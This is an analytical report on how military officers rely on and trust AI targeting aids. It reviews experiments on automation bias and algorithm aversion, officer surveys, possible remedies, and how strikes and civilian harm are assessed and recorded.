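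Testers therefore have to report two rates. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer approves, here 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. Under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that the officer refuses, here 9 out of 180, or 5 per cent. An officer could bring the first rate to zero by refusing everything, or the second by approving everything, without using any judgement. Someone who refused three in ten recommendations at random would also stop about six wrongful attacks, but would refuse about 54 right recommendations. The officer in the test refused only nine, which suggests some ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

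In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, how often people agreed with the AI or how often they changed their minds. Of the 22 experiments, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and eight under-reliance.

Even the two rates do not show whether the software caused the mistakes. To find that out, testers have to record the officer's own judgement before the advice appears. Suppose the officer would at first have refused 10 of the 20 wrong targets, then kept to that view in six cases and gave way in four. Of the 180 right targets, the officer would at first have refused 30, then accepted the advice on 21 and still refused nine. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two ratios for cases like these, in which the person and the machine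 initially disagree:

relative self-reliance = right judgements kept ÷ (right judgements kept + right judgements abandoned) = 6 ÷ 10 = 60 per cent

relative AI reliance = wrong judgements corrected ÷ (wrong judgements corrected + wrong judgements kept) = 21 ÷ 30 = 70 per cent

Only four of the 14 wrongful approvals are clear cases of automation bias. In the other ten, the officer's own reading of the evidence was wrong, and a warning about trusting machines would probably not have helped. Working alone, the officer would have been right in 160 cases, or 80 per cent. The advice therefore helped overall, even though it led to four wrongful attacks.

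*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same categories to study AI that makes systematic errors. Testers should include both random and systematic errors, because an officer who catches the random ones may still accept a systematic one every time, such as software mistaking a tractor for a rocket launcher.

Twenty errors are also too few to judge one officer reliably. An officer who catches six of 20 may have a true catch rate between about 15 and 52 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the officer catches 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 22 to 40 per cent. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an officer would have to review 1,000 cases to see 100 errors, which would take about 167 hours at ten minutes per case. A force can divide the cases among many officers, but it then learns more about the unit than about any one officer.

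### Israeli personnel and a replica of a real system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest military experiment so far, found too little reliance on AI, at least relative to reliance on people. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published the study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting aid and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

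In a study that Shereshevsky describes, participants read intelligence about a target and decided whether to approve a strike. Some believed the intelligence came from human officers, and others believed it came from software. Participants were more willing to approve the strike when they believed the source was human, and the gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky does not say how large the gap was.

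The second experiment added explanatory detail. Each scenario showed three pieces of source data, according to a reader who described the paper's figures in a comment under Schneier's post. According to the abstract, such features reduced the aversion to the algorithm and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky writes that the added detail eliminated the gap. The same reader writes that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, approval may depend on who reviews a target as well as on the information they see.

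These results are good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. They are weaker evidence on whether soldiers catch its mistakes. The 200-case test can measure that, because the organisers know which recommendations are wrong. The Israeli comparison measures how approval changes with the supposed source of the same kind of intelligence. If officers approve 60 per cent of strikes based on human intelligence and 50 per cent of those based on the software's, the lower figure is a fault only if the software is about as reliable as the people. The gap may instead mean that officers trust their human colleagues too much.

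In this study, "no automation bias" means that participants did not defer to software more than to people. They could still have approved many bad recommendations from both. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report a May 2025 test of 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited at the US Military Academy at West Point. The task had a right answer. Cadets used the wing taper, wing tips and tail in a drawing of an aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy.

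After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten real ones. Cadets had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, saw advice from what the screen described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right half the time, and about one round in nine had no advice. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, taken from a 2022 survey that used the same task.

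The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These percentages appear to understate the risk, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. (If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine, they would have had about 524 rounds with advice, right or wrong.) Kahn and her co-authors also estimated how often participants followed the advice when it was wrong, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. The estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (margin of error 4.4 to 12.1 per cent) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3 per cent).

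The cadets were misled about half as often as the public. Their education is a plausible reason, since West Point teaches all its students about military technology and AI, but the study cannot establish this because the groups differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, and these cadets had volunteered for the study. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52 per cent, barely above guessing. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill. The public had also taken the test three years earlier than the cadets, in nine countries.

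The study's figures for algorithm aversion are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But they counted people as following the advice only if they switched to it, so they seem to have counted cadets as averse even when the AI confirmed their correct first answer. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. For cadets, who were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, confidence is the more likely explanation.

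Cadets also responded to information about the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as having had "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be in a force with honest test reports. But both advisers in the experiment were right half the time, so the cadets were responding to a label that had no bearing on the quality of the advice. A manufacturer's inflated claims might influence them in the same way.

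### Nine thousand adults in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the 2022 survey behind that comparison in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave the aircraft task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

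The results roughly followed that curve. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent of the time for those with a perfect score.

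Half of the advice was right, however, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake, and the switching rate alone does not show that the peak of the curve is automation bias. The paper's appendix is more useful because it compares switches that corrected an error with switches that created one. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people decide when to follow it, although people with that knowledge may differ from the rest in other ways.

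### A robot that advised at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much heavier reliance in a drone simulation. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

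The robot's opinions were random, and participants received no feedback on their own accuracy or the robot's. In the first experiment, 135 people at a university faced a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In the second, 423 people took part online. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 67.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot disagreed in half of the trials, so the loss of accuracy across all trials was roughly half as large.

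Making the robot less humanlike changed little. People still reversed their decisions 65.1 per cent of the time when the machine displayed its advice in a text box and did not speak during the task. This result is relevant to targeting, where AI recommendations appear on a screen. However, Holbrook and colleagues did not intend to model military procedure, and the participants had no sensor history, second source or colleague to consult.

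### Why the results differ

| Participants | Decision | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approve a strike | Approval on the software's intelligence against human intelligence | Lower for software |
| 236 West Point cadets | Identify an aircraft | Switching to wrong AI advice | 8.3%, adjusted |
| 702 young adults | Identify an aircraft | Switching to wrong AI advice | 18.2%, adjusted |
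| About 9,000 adults | Identify an aircraft | Any switch after AI advice | 16–25%, by background in AI |
| 135 people at a university, 423 online | Recall a symbol, then fire or withdraw | Reversal after the robot disagreed | 58.3% and 67.3% |

Part of the difference lies in the last two columns, because a switch, a mistaken switch and a refusal to approve are different acts. The rest probably depends more on the task than on how people feel about machines.

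The biggest difference is whether participants could check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, the evidence was on the screen. In the drone simulation it was no longer visible, and people rated their confidence in their first answer at only about 55 out of 100. Those who then switched to the robot's answer had been less confident than those who kept their own (about 49 against 66 in the first experiment). It is sensible to defer to a competent partner when unsure of one's memory, and if the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, switching would have raised their accuracy. But they mistakenly assumed that it was competent, and without feedback they had no direct way to find out. An officer who approves a strike and never sees a damage report likewise has no direct way to find out whether the AI's advice was right.

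People appear to be more cautious about killing when the stakes are higher, whatever the source of the advice. The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to rely on software when a strike would harm many civilians. In the drone simulation, people who had first seen civilians were less willing to change their minds than people who had first seen enemies. The aircraft task had no bystanders. No one died in any of the experiments, and no participant had to fear that a friend would die if they refused.

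Time pressure slightly increased reliance on AI. In the nine-country survey, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and could allow less time. Pressure in real operations comes as much from time limits as from a backlog of decisions, which the survey did not include.

Repeated use may matter most in a headquarters, but these experiments barely test its effect. Ten or 12 decisions are too few for someone to get used to a system. In the aircraft task the advice was also wrong half the time, so anyone who checked it soon found errors. An officer using a program that is wrong one time in ten would see long runs of good recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with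 automation of varying accuracy. The cadets' results may therefore understate how much they would over-rely on AI as officers, after months with a system that is usually right.

### Experiments and accounts from the war

The Israeli experiment seems at first to conflict with the accounts of Abraham's sources, who described approving Lavender's targets after about 20 seconds. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of decisions that were each legally defensible. In a footnote, however, Kahn and colleagues say the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably incorrect, and they attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted.

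These accounts can be true at the same time. A commander who accepts a lower confidence score may also accept a shorter review. An officer who reports in a survey that they distrust software may still approve its targets all day because the army has told officers to adopt its lists. That would be over-reliance by the organisation, and testing the officer for automation bias would not detect it. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, warning that standing procedures can require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

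The experiments also told people where the advice came from. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been obtained. Commanders cannot be wary of a machine if they do not know it was involved, so the aversion in *Black Box Warfare* may disappear in practice without any improvement in judgement. The simplest precaution is to label every item by its source.

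Experiments cannot show how many wrong targets officers approved in Gaza, because the participants were not working under those orders, with those losses, for months. Testimony from the war is strong evidence about the procedure, but it cannot show this number either. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to know which recommendations were wrong and whether officers rejected them. To attribute it to the software, they would also have to know whether the same officers would have approved a human analyst's nominations just as quickly.

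### Explanations and first judgements as remedies

Testers need to measure both kinds of error to know whether a remedy is worth adopting. Suppose that explanations make the officer in the 200-case test more willing to rely on the program. Approvals of right recommendations rise from 171 to 178, and approvals of wrong ones from 14 to 17. Accuracy improves from 88.5 to 90.5 per cent and aversion falls. Testers who compared only approval rates would consider this a success, even though three more wrongful attacks go ahead.

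Explanations in *Black Box Warfare* closed the gap between human and machine sources, but this does not show that participants distinguished good targets from bad ones. The wider evidence is mixed. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have often found that explanations cause over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes the opposite claim in its title. In Raees and Papangelis's summary, explanations that point to similar examples or to the features behind a result had no effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did showing how uncertain the AI was, but one form of deductive explanation helped.

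These findings may differ because some explanations make errors easier to see and others don't. "High score because of phone contacts" sounds like a reason but gives the officer nothing to check. Recordings of the calls, with a note that all six were to one brother, would let the officer reject the inference. Raees and Papangelis also report that people rely less blindly on AI when the benefit of being right clearly outweighs the effort of checking. Designers can reduce that effort by putting the evidence one click away.

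Making people think for themselves has better support. Raees and Papangelis list positive results for second opinions and for "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make users engage with a problem before accepting an answer. In targeting, the obvious way to do this is to ask officers for their judgement before showing them the AI's advice. But participants in the drone simulation always judged first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Judging first helps if officers have evidence to base their judgement on. Without evidence, they will probably abandon their answers as easily as those participants did. Asking for a first judgement also leaves a record of who gave way to the software and when.

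Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used lay people or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. A remedy that worked in these experiments may fail with an intelligence officer on a night shift.

### Seeded errors, training and rotation

Seeded errors, like the 20 in the opening example, mainly measure reliance. It is uncertain whether they also improve it, and Raees and Papangelis's summary does not include them among its remedies. The finding about consistently accurate automation gives some reason to think they could help, since officers who regularly meet errors may stay more alert. But officers may also start refusing good recommendations, so the organisers need to count those refusals too. Seeded errors should be used only in exercises, because in live operations a false target that slipped through could lead to a real attack. They should also be as rare as the program's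 real errors, because officers who expect every second case to be a trap will not behave as they normally would.

Some indirect evidence suggests that training helps. The West Point cadets had a low rate of following wrong advice, but they were not assigned to the academy at random, so their training may not be the reason. In the nine-country study, people with a middling background in AI switched more often than people with almost none, so a one-day introduction could leave officers confident but no better at spotting errors. Knowledge of the subject is no guarantee either, since Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge among the factors that had a negative influence. A force could test its own course by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of officers and then having the whole group work through the same 200 cases. The course should include feedback, because people who never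 learn which answers were wrong cannot adjust their trust.

None of these experiments tested rotation, and the case for it rests on what is generally known about fatigue and boredom. A unit can test it with little effort by placing half of the seeded errors in the first hour of a shift and half in the last. If its officers catch 60 of 100 early errors but only 20 of 100 late ones, the shifts are too long. If both figures are low and similar, rotation will not help, and the unit should look at the evidence on the screen or the time allowed for each case.

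## How human involvement affects operators' trust

"Trust" can mean a stated attitude, such as ticking "strongly trust" on a questionnaire, willingness to work with a system, such as taking it on a mission or supporting its purchase, or reliance on it in a particular decision. The 200-case test measures reliance. Its seeded errors show whether officers follow bad advice, but not what they think of the system or whether they would choose to work with it.

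People's attitudes toward AI systems and willingness to use them matter for control because they influence which systems a force adopts, how widely commanders set a weapon's limits and how closely crews watch it. In a US Army War College podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, the philosopher Adam Henschke distinguishes trusting something from whether it is worthy of trust. Involving people in targeting makes control worse if it leads them to put more trust in an unreliable program.

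### Oversight, accuracy and civilian deaths

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The United States draws its generals and admirals from this group. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the results. The survey used a conjoint design, in which people rate made-up descriptions and a computer picks each feature at random. An officer might read about an airborne system that gathers intelligence with moderate precision, acts fully autonomously and results in 20 to 22 civilian deaths, and then about a ground system with different features.

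Each officer rated nine descriptions, which produced more than 800 ratings. Because the features vary independently, they balance out over many ratings. The difference between the average rating of fully autonomous systems and that of systems under shared control therefore shows how much autonomy matters by itself.

Lushenko varied nine features: the platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country used the technology. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows the effects on the original 1-to-5 scale.

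| Change in the description | Effect on trust, 0 to 1 | In points, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.20 |
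| Most civilian deaths instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 | −1.24 |

Removing human control reduced trust about as much as removing international regulation did, and less than a third as much as the highest civilian death toll in the survey. The size of each effect depends on the range the survey covered, and a smaller range of civilian deaths would have produced a smaller effect. The results therefore don't give a general ranking of what officers care about.

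Officers trusted systems under shared control most and manually operated ones less, so more human control did not always mean more trust. They seem to have wanted the machine to contribute something. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent precision for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", so for that officer greater accuracy could partly make up for the lack of an accountable human.

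Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but their trust in even fully autonomous systems averaged about 3.4 out of 5, slightly above neutral. The survey told officers how each system had performed, including how many civilians had died. Before a real strike, nobody knows how many civilians will die, so officers have to judge the system partly by how it works and who oversees it. Human oversight might therefore affect their trust more than it did in the survey.

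The survey is better evidence about targeting than about whether to go to war, although the 2026 article presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those in an escalating crisis. The officers read about an Army technology in a large war against a peer adversary, and Lushenko's earlier account of the survey, *Trust but verify* (2024), describes it as a study of partnership with machines on the battlefield. The officers reacted to the words "human control" in a description and did not exercise any control themselves, so the survey cannot show how exercising it would have affected their trust.

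### Supporting a technology without trusting it

Lushenko ran a separate experiment at the two colleges in the same month, which he described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). Four groups of officers read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a description without those details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

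When AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in the baseline group. Under human oversight, it was 10.5 per cent lower than in the baseline group.

For battlefield decisions under machine oversight, support was about 6.5 per cent above the baseline, and officers supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their preferences. In the podcast he goes further, saying that senior officers have learned from their institution's culture to support capabilities they don't trust, because military leaders present AI as decisive.

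The experiment did not test that explanation, and a less troubling one is possible. An officer can reasonably support developing a weapon that is not yet trustworthy, particularly if an adversary is building the same thing. A 3 for trust and a 4 for support are responses to different questions, so the gap between them does not prove inconsistency.

The finding still matters to anyone who judges control by how many people use a system. The Pentagon's testimony to Congress counted the users that Maven had gained, but officers with doubts about a program may use it because their headquarters has adopted it. Their doubts are useful if they lead to closer checks. But officers who believe their superiors have already decided to use the program may keep their doubts to themselves and approve the targets anyway.

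### Cadets and soldiers

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at American universities to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

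This combination is worrying, but it does not show that the cadets would approve bad targets. The West Point cadets in the aircraft test followed wrong advice less often than the public did, and a person can think well of AI in general and still check a particular answer carefully. The cadets and the senior officers also differed in age, experience and responsibility, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these differences. In Lushenko's other experiment, officers with more education trusted military AI less.

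The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who appears in the podcast with Henschke and Lushenko, argues that being used to a technology does not necessarily mean understanding it well. He therefore disagrees with people who expect young officers to use AI well because they grew up with computers. People may lose their early fears of a technology because experience has shown those fears to be groundless, or because they no longer notice what they have given up.

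*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, many of whom had just taken part in field exercises. Some would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, some would accept one if a person gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would leave identification and engagement to the AI. They were generally more comfortable with AI for detection or surveillance than with lethal AI.

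The soldiers wanted commanders and operators to be able to control a weapon throughout the kill chain, above all through an emergency stop. To judge a system, decision-makers wanted direct experience of it in varied and difficult conditions or, as the next best option, accounts from soldiers who had such experience. The decision-makers also wanted test results from people with no stake in the outcome. These requests are sensible because each would give them evidence of how the weapon performs.

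The soldiers' answers about accuracy and confidence are harder to reconcile. In written comments, soldiers wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent. But when 22 soldiers were asked how confident an AI would have to be before they acted at different steps of the kill chain, their average answers were between 70 and 80 per cent. If a program's confidence values are accurate, a quarter of the identifications it makes with 75 per cent confidence are wrong. Some of the actions may have been harmless, such as moving a camera, and Mezzacappa and colleagues warn that the sample is small. Still, the answers suggest that soldiers need to learn what a confidence value means before they can judge whether it justifies trust.

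### What the public accepts

Public attitudes matter less to a weapon's crew, but they affect which military uses of AI governments can justify. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, on how appropriate they found six such uses. In every country, respondents supported non-lethal uses more than lethal ones. Support for lethal uses fell as automation increased, and it was lowest in every country for a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

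Even that system was not widely rejected. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would be right for a scale starting at zero.) The question described a defence system, and respondents might have rated an offensive weapon lower.

People who thought AI would benefit society were considerably more supportive of its military use. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support across the six uses, but it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system.

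The survey is weaker evidence about degrees of human control than its design suggests. It classifies AI that identifies targets for future air strikes as decision support, and AI that suggests attack options during combat as having a human in the loop. But the two tasks also differ in urgency, and neither description mentions what the person does. Only the description of the autonomous system refers to human intervention. The results are good evidence that people dislike the absence of human intervention, but not that they would distinguish a 10-minute review from a 20-second one.

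### How involvement can raise or lower trust

Respondents in all these surveys answer questions about systems that somebody else designed and described. Operators who take part in the work see mistakes, change settings and get to know the people around them, each of which can affect their trust differently.

Correcting a system tends to lower people's trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), people worked with a simulated program that detected objects in images. Those who gave the program feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), which covers three experiments, reports the same effect for tasks with an objectively correct answer.

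The task in these experiments is close to that of an analyst who corrects a vision program's marks on drone footage. Some loss of trust is appropriate if the analyst had overestimated the program, but trust should recover when the program improves, and it did not. A plausible reason is that correcting mistakes draws attention to them and away from the many cases the program gets right. A unit could counter this by showing analysts the program's error rate on a fixed set of images before and after their corrections.

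Being able to change a model's output can make people more willing to use it. In an experiment with 180 people, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found that 73.9 per cent chose to use a model when they could adjust its predictions within limits, compared with 51.1 per cent when they could not. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference by itself; 63.9 per cent chose the transparent model and 60.2 per cent the opaque one. Similarly, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of underwater threat detection, cites earlier research in which trust rose when operators had authority over how a system functioned. It adds that forces often introduce automation with little input from its future users, who then learn little about its purpose and capabilities.

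These results do not contradict the feedback experiments, because people may be willing to use a model they consider mediocre if they can correct its answers. But being able to adjust a model's predictions does not make the model better, so this greater willingness is justified only if people's adjustments improve the result.

Setting a weapon's limits is a more promising kind of involvement because it can change how often the weapon makes mistakes. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object once in 50 encounters near a town, but once in 1,000 on the open sea. A commander who restricts it to the sea has good reason to trust it more. One who simply approves the manufacturer's default area may feel just as responsible, and so just as confident, without having made anyone safer. Choosing a setting can also make people reluctant to admit that it was wrong, especially if they expect to be blamed.

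A stop button gives operators who supervise a weapon a reason to trust it if they are alerted early enough to press the button. Otherwise, the button makes them overconfident.

Involving more people can also inflate trust, because each may assume that somebody else has checked. If three people review each nomination and each independently catches half of the wrong ones, 12.5 per cent of the errors get through. If each relaxes because of the other two and catches only one in ten, about 73 per cent get through, compared with 50 per cent for one careful reviewer. The team might then trust the nominations more than a single reviewer would, even though it lets more bad ones through. To prevent this, the file should show what each person examined, not just that they signed it.

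Whether involvement raises operators' trust therefore depends on what they do, and what they learn or change determines whether that trust is deserved. Current evidence favors involvement that lets operators see both the system's successes and its failures, or that reduces its errors, over requiring a signature at every stage, which does neither.

### Studies that come close to the whole sequence

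No published experiment appears to have varied people's involvement from sensing through to engagement and measured the effect on their trust. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) comes closest. In its mission-planning task, participants assessed the situation and later the mission, saw the AI's evaluation after each assessment, and then made a final decision. The researchers measured participants' general tendency to trust beforehand and their trust in the system after ten trials. But the task required no relevant experience, and it covered only planning, not a strike or an assessment of its results.

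The US Army has measured trust in more realistic conditions. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme with 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop exercise to live firing. In one exercise, 11 members of a platoon completed questionnaires before and after training on an armed drone, after platoon missions and after company missions. In another, 18 soldiers in three groups used drones, with different levels of success, until all three drones had broken.

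Measuring trust repeatedly in this way could show how it changes with experience. However, the paper reports no trust scores, and its statistical analysis suggested that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly. The soldiers also had to learn and operate a finished weapon, and the programme did not compare those who had helped choose its targets or set its limits with those who had not.

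Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, replaced the people with equations. They simulated an hour in which an operator and an AI assess the proportionality of a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city, where the attack might cut hospital links. Six quantities change over time, including the operator's trust and the authority delegated to the AI. The rule for authority is

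change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

With the chosen starting values, this comes to 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18, so the AI's authority begins to rise. In the simulation, it rose slowly for half an hour, until trust collapsed and the AI lost it. The attack's proportionality score was positive for only 44 per cent of the hour.

The simulation is not evidence that trust leads people to delegate, because Maathuis and Cools put that relationship into the equation and chose its strength. The equation for trust itself looks wrong:

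change in trust = *a* × performance gap − *b* × explanation quality.

In the model as printed, better explanations reduce trust, although the paper says that the explanation term should prevent reliance on poorly justified recommendations. The AI also starts out less competent than the operator (0.40 against 0.50). If the performance gap is the difference between these values, the explanation and performance terms both reduce trust from the start. The model is more useful as a set of guesses that researchers could test on real officers.

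### The experiment that would answer the question

*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, lists four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An experiment could give officers a part in any of the four:

- In sensing, they check a sample of the software's detections and some of the footage it left unmarked.
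- In analysis, they open the evidence behind each nomination.
- In the decision, they set the threshold, area and duration.
- In engagement, they watch the simulated attack and can stop it.

Randomly assigning officers to take part or not in each of the four functions gives 16 combinations. Half the officers in each combination should use a reliable version of the system and half an unreliable one, without knowing which they have. Without this comparison, the experiment could show that involvement raises trust, but not whether the trust is deserved. The invented results below are average trust ratings from 1 to 5.

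| Arrangement | System right 95% of the time | System right 75% of the time | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers only approve | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Involvement informs them | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Involvement reassures them | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The gap between officers' trust in good systems and their trust in bad ones is the figure to compare. A force that looked only at average trust would choose the arrangement in the last row, where officers cannot tell a good system from a bad one, and reject the one in the middle row because average trust fell.

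The experiment must also separate involvement from familiarity. Officers who do not take part in a function should spend the same time watching a recording of another team doing it. Some should hear that a colleague has already checked the nominations, to see whether this alone raises their trust. The study would have to run for several weeks, because *Understanding Is Key*, a case study of automated control on British railways, notes that almost all experiments linking trust to the use of automation took place in laboratories. The researchers should record what officers approve as well as how they rate the system, since officers' attitudes may change without affecting their decisions.

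If involvement in one function widens the gap by half a point, a study of about 500 officers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of one point. Lushenko's cadet survey had about as many participants, but this study would take far more of each person's time.

Before an exercise with known answers, a unit's commander can ask each officer how many of the system's next 100 recommendations will be wrong. If the officers who helped to set up the system expect five errors and it makes 20, they have not learned from their involvement how far to trust it.

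## Checking the strike and assigning responsibility

The organisers of an exercise know which recommendations were wrong, but after a real strike the force has to find out during assessment, the last phase of the targeting cycle, often without anyone on the ground to check. The assessment also supplies much of the evidence needed to hold anyone responsible.

### Damage and civilian harm

US forces assess damage in three stages, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The first two answer basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. The early stages compare the result with the target file,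 so if the file was wrong, a strike that destroys a clinic can look like a complete success.

Harm to civilians is harder to see, because an aircraft's camera seldom shows who was inside a building. Outside monitors therefore collect local reports, photographs and the names of the dead. After the strike on a school in Iran in February 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) matched names on victim lists with details on body bags and caskets.

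Military and outside counts of civilian deaths can differ widely. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American operations there killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces had confirmed five deaths. Local reports may describe fighters as civilians, but the military's first assessments have also been wrong. On 1 April 2018, an American air strike near the Somali town of El Buur killed a woman and a child. US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and admitted the two deaths a year later, as The Intercept (2019) reported.

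Persistent outside documentation may help. Airwars, which had documented the US campaign in Yemen strike by strike, reports in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) that the Pentagon acknowledged those deaths in an August 2026 report to Congress. The two strikes took place the year before. Africa Command has become less open about its strikes in Somalia. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, counts 106 strikes that the command acknowledged this year, but the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

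These counts matter for the software as well as for the families. If staff record a strike on the wrong building as a success, a developer may later use the file as an example of a correctly identified target, and the retrained program becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

### What the record has to contain

To explain a wrongful strike, an investigator has to reconstruct what the software produced and what people did with it. Much of this evidence disappears quickly because developers update the model, new data overwrite the old, and an officer who approved fifty files that day may not remember the one behind the strike.

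| What the force keeps | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the software has changed since the strike, and who chose the threshold |
| Inputs, with dates and sources | Whether the evidence was old or came from one place |
| The score, ranking or text that the software produced | Whether the error existed before a person saw the file |
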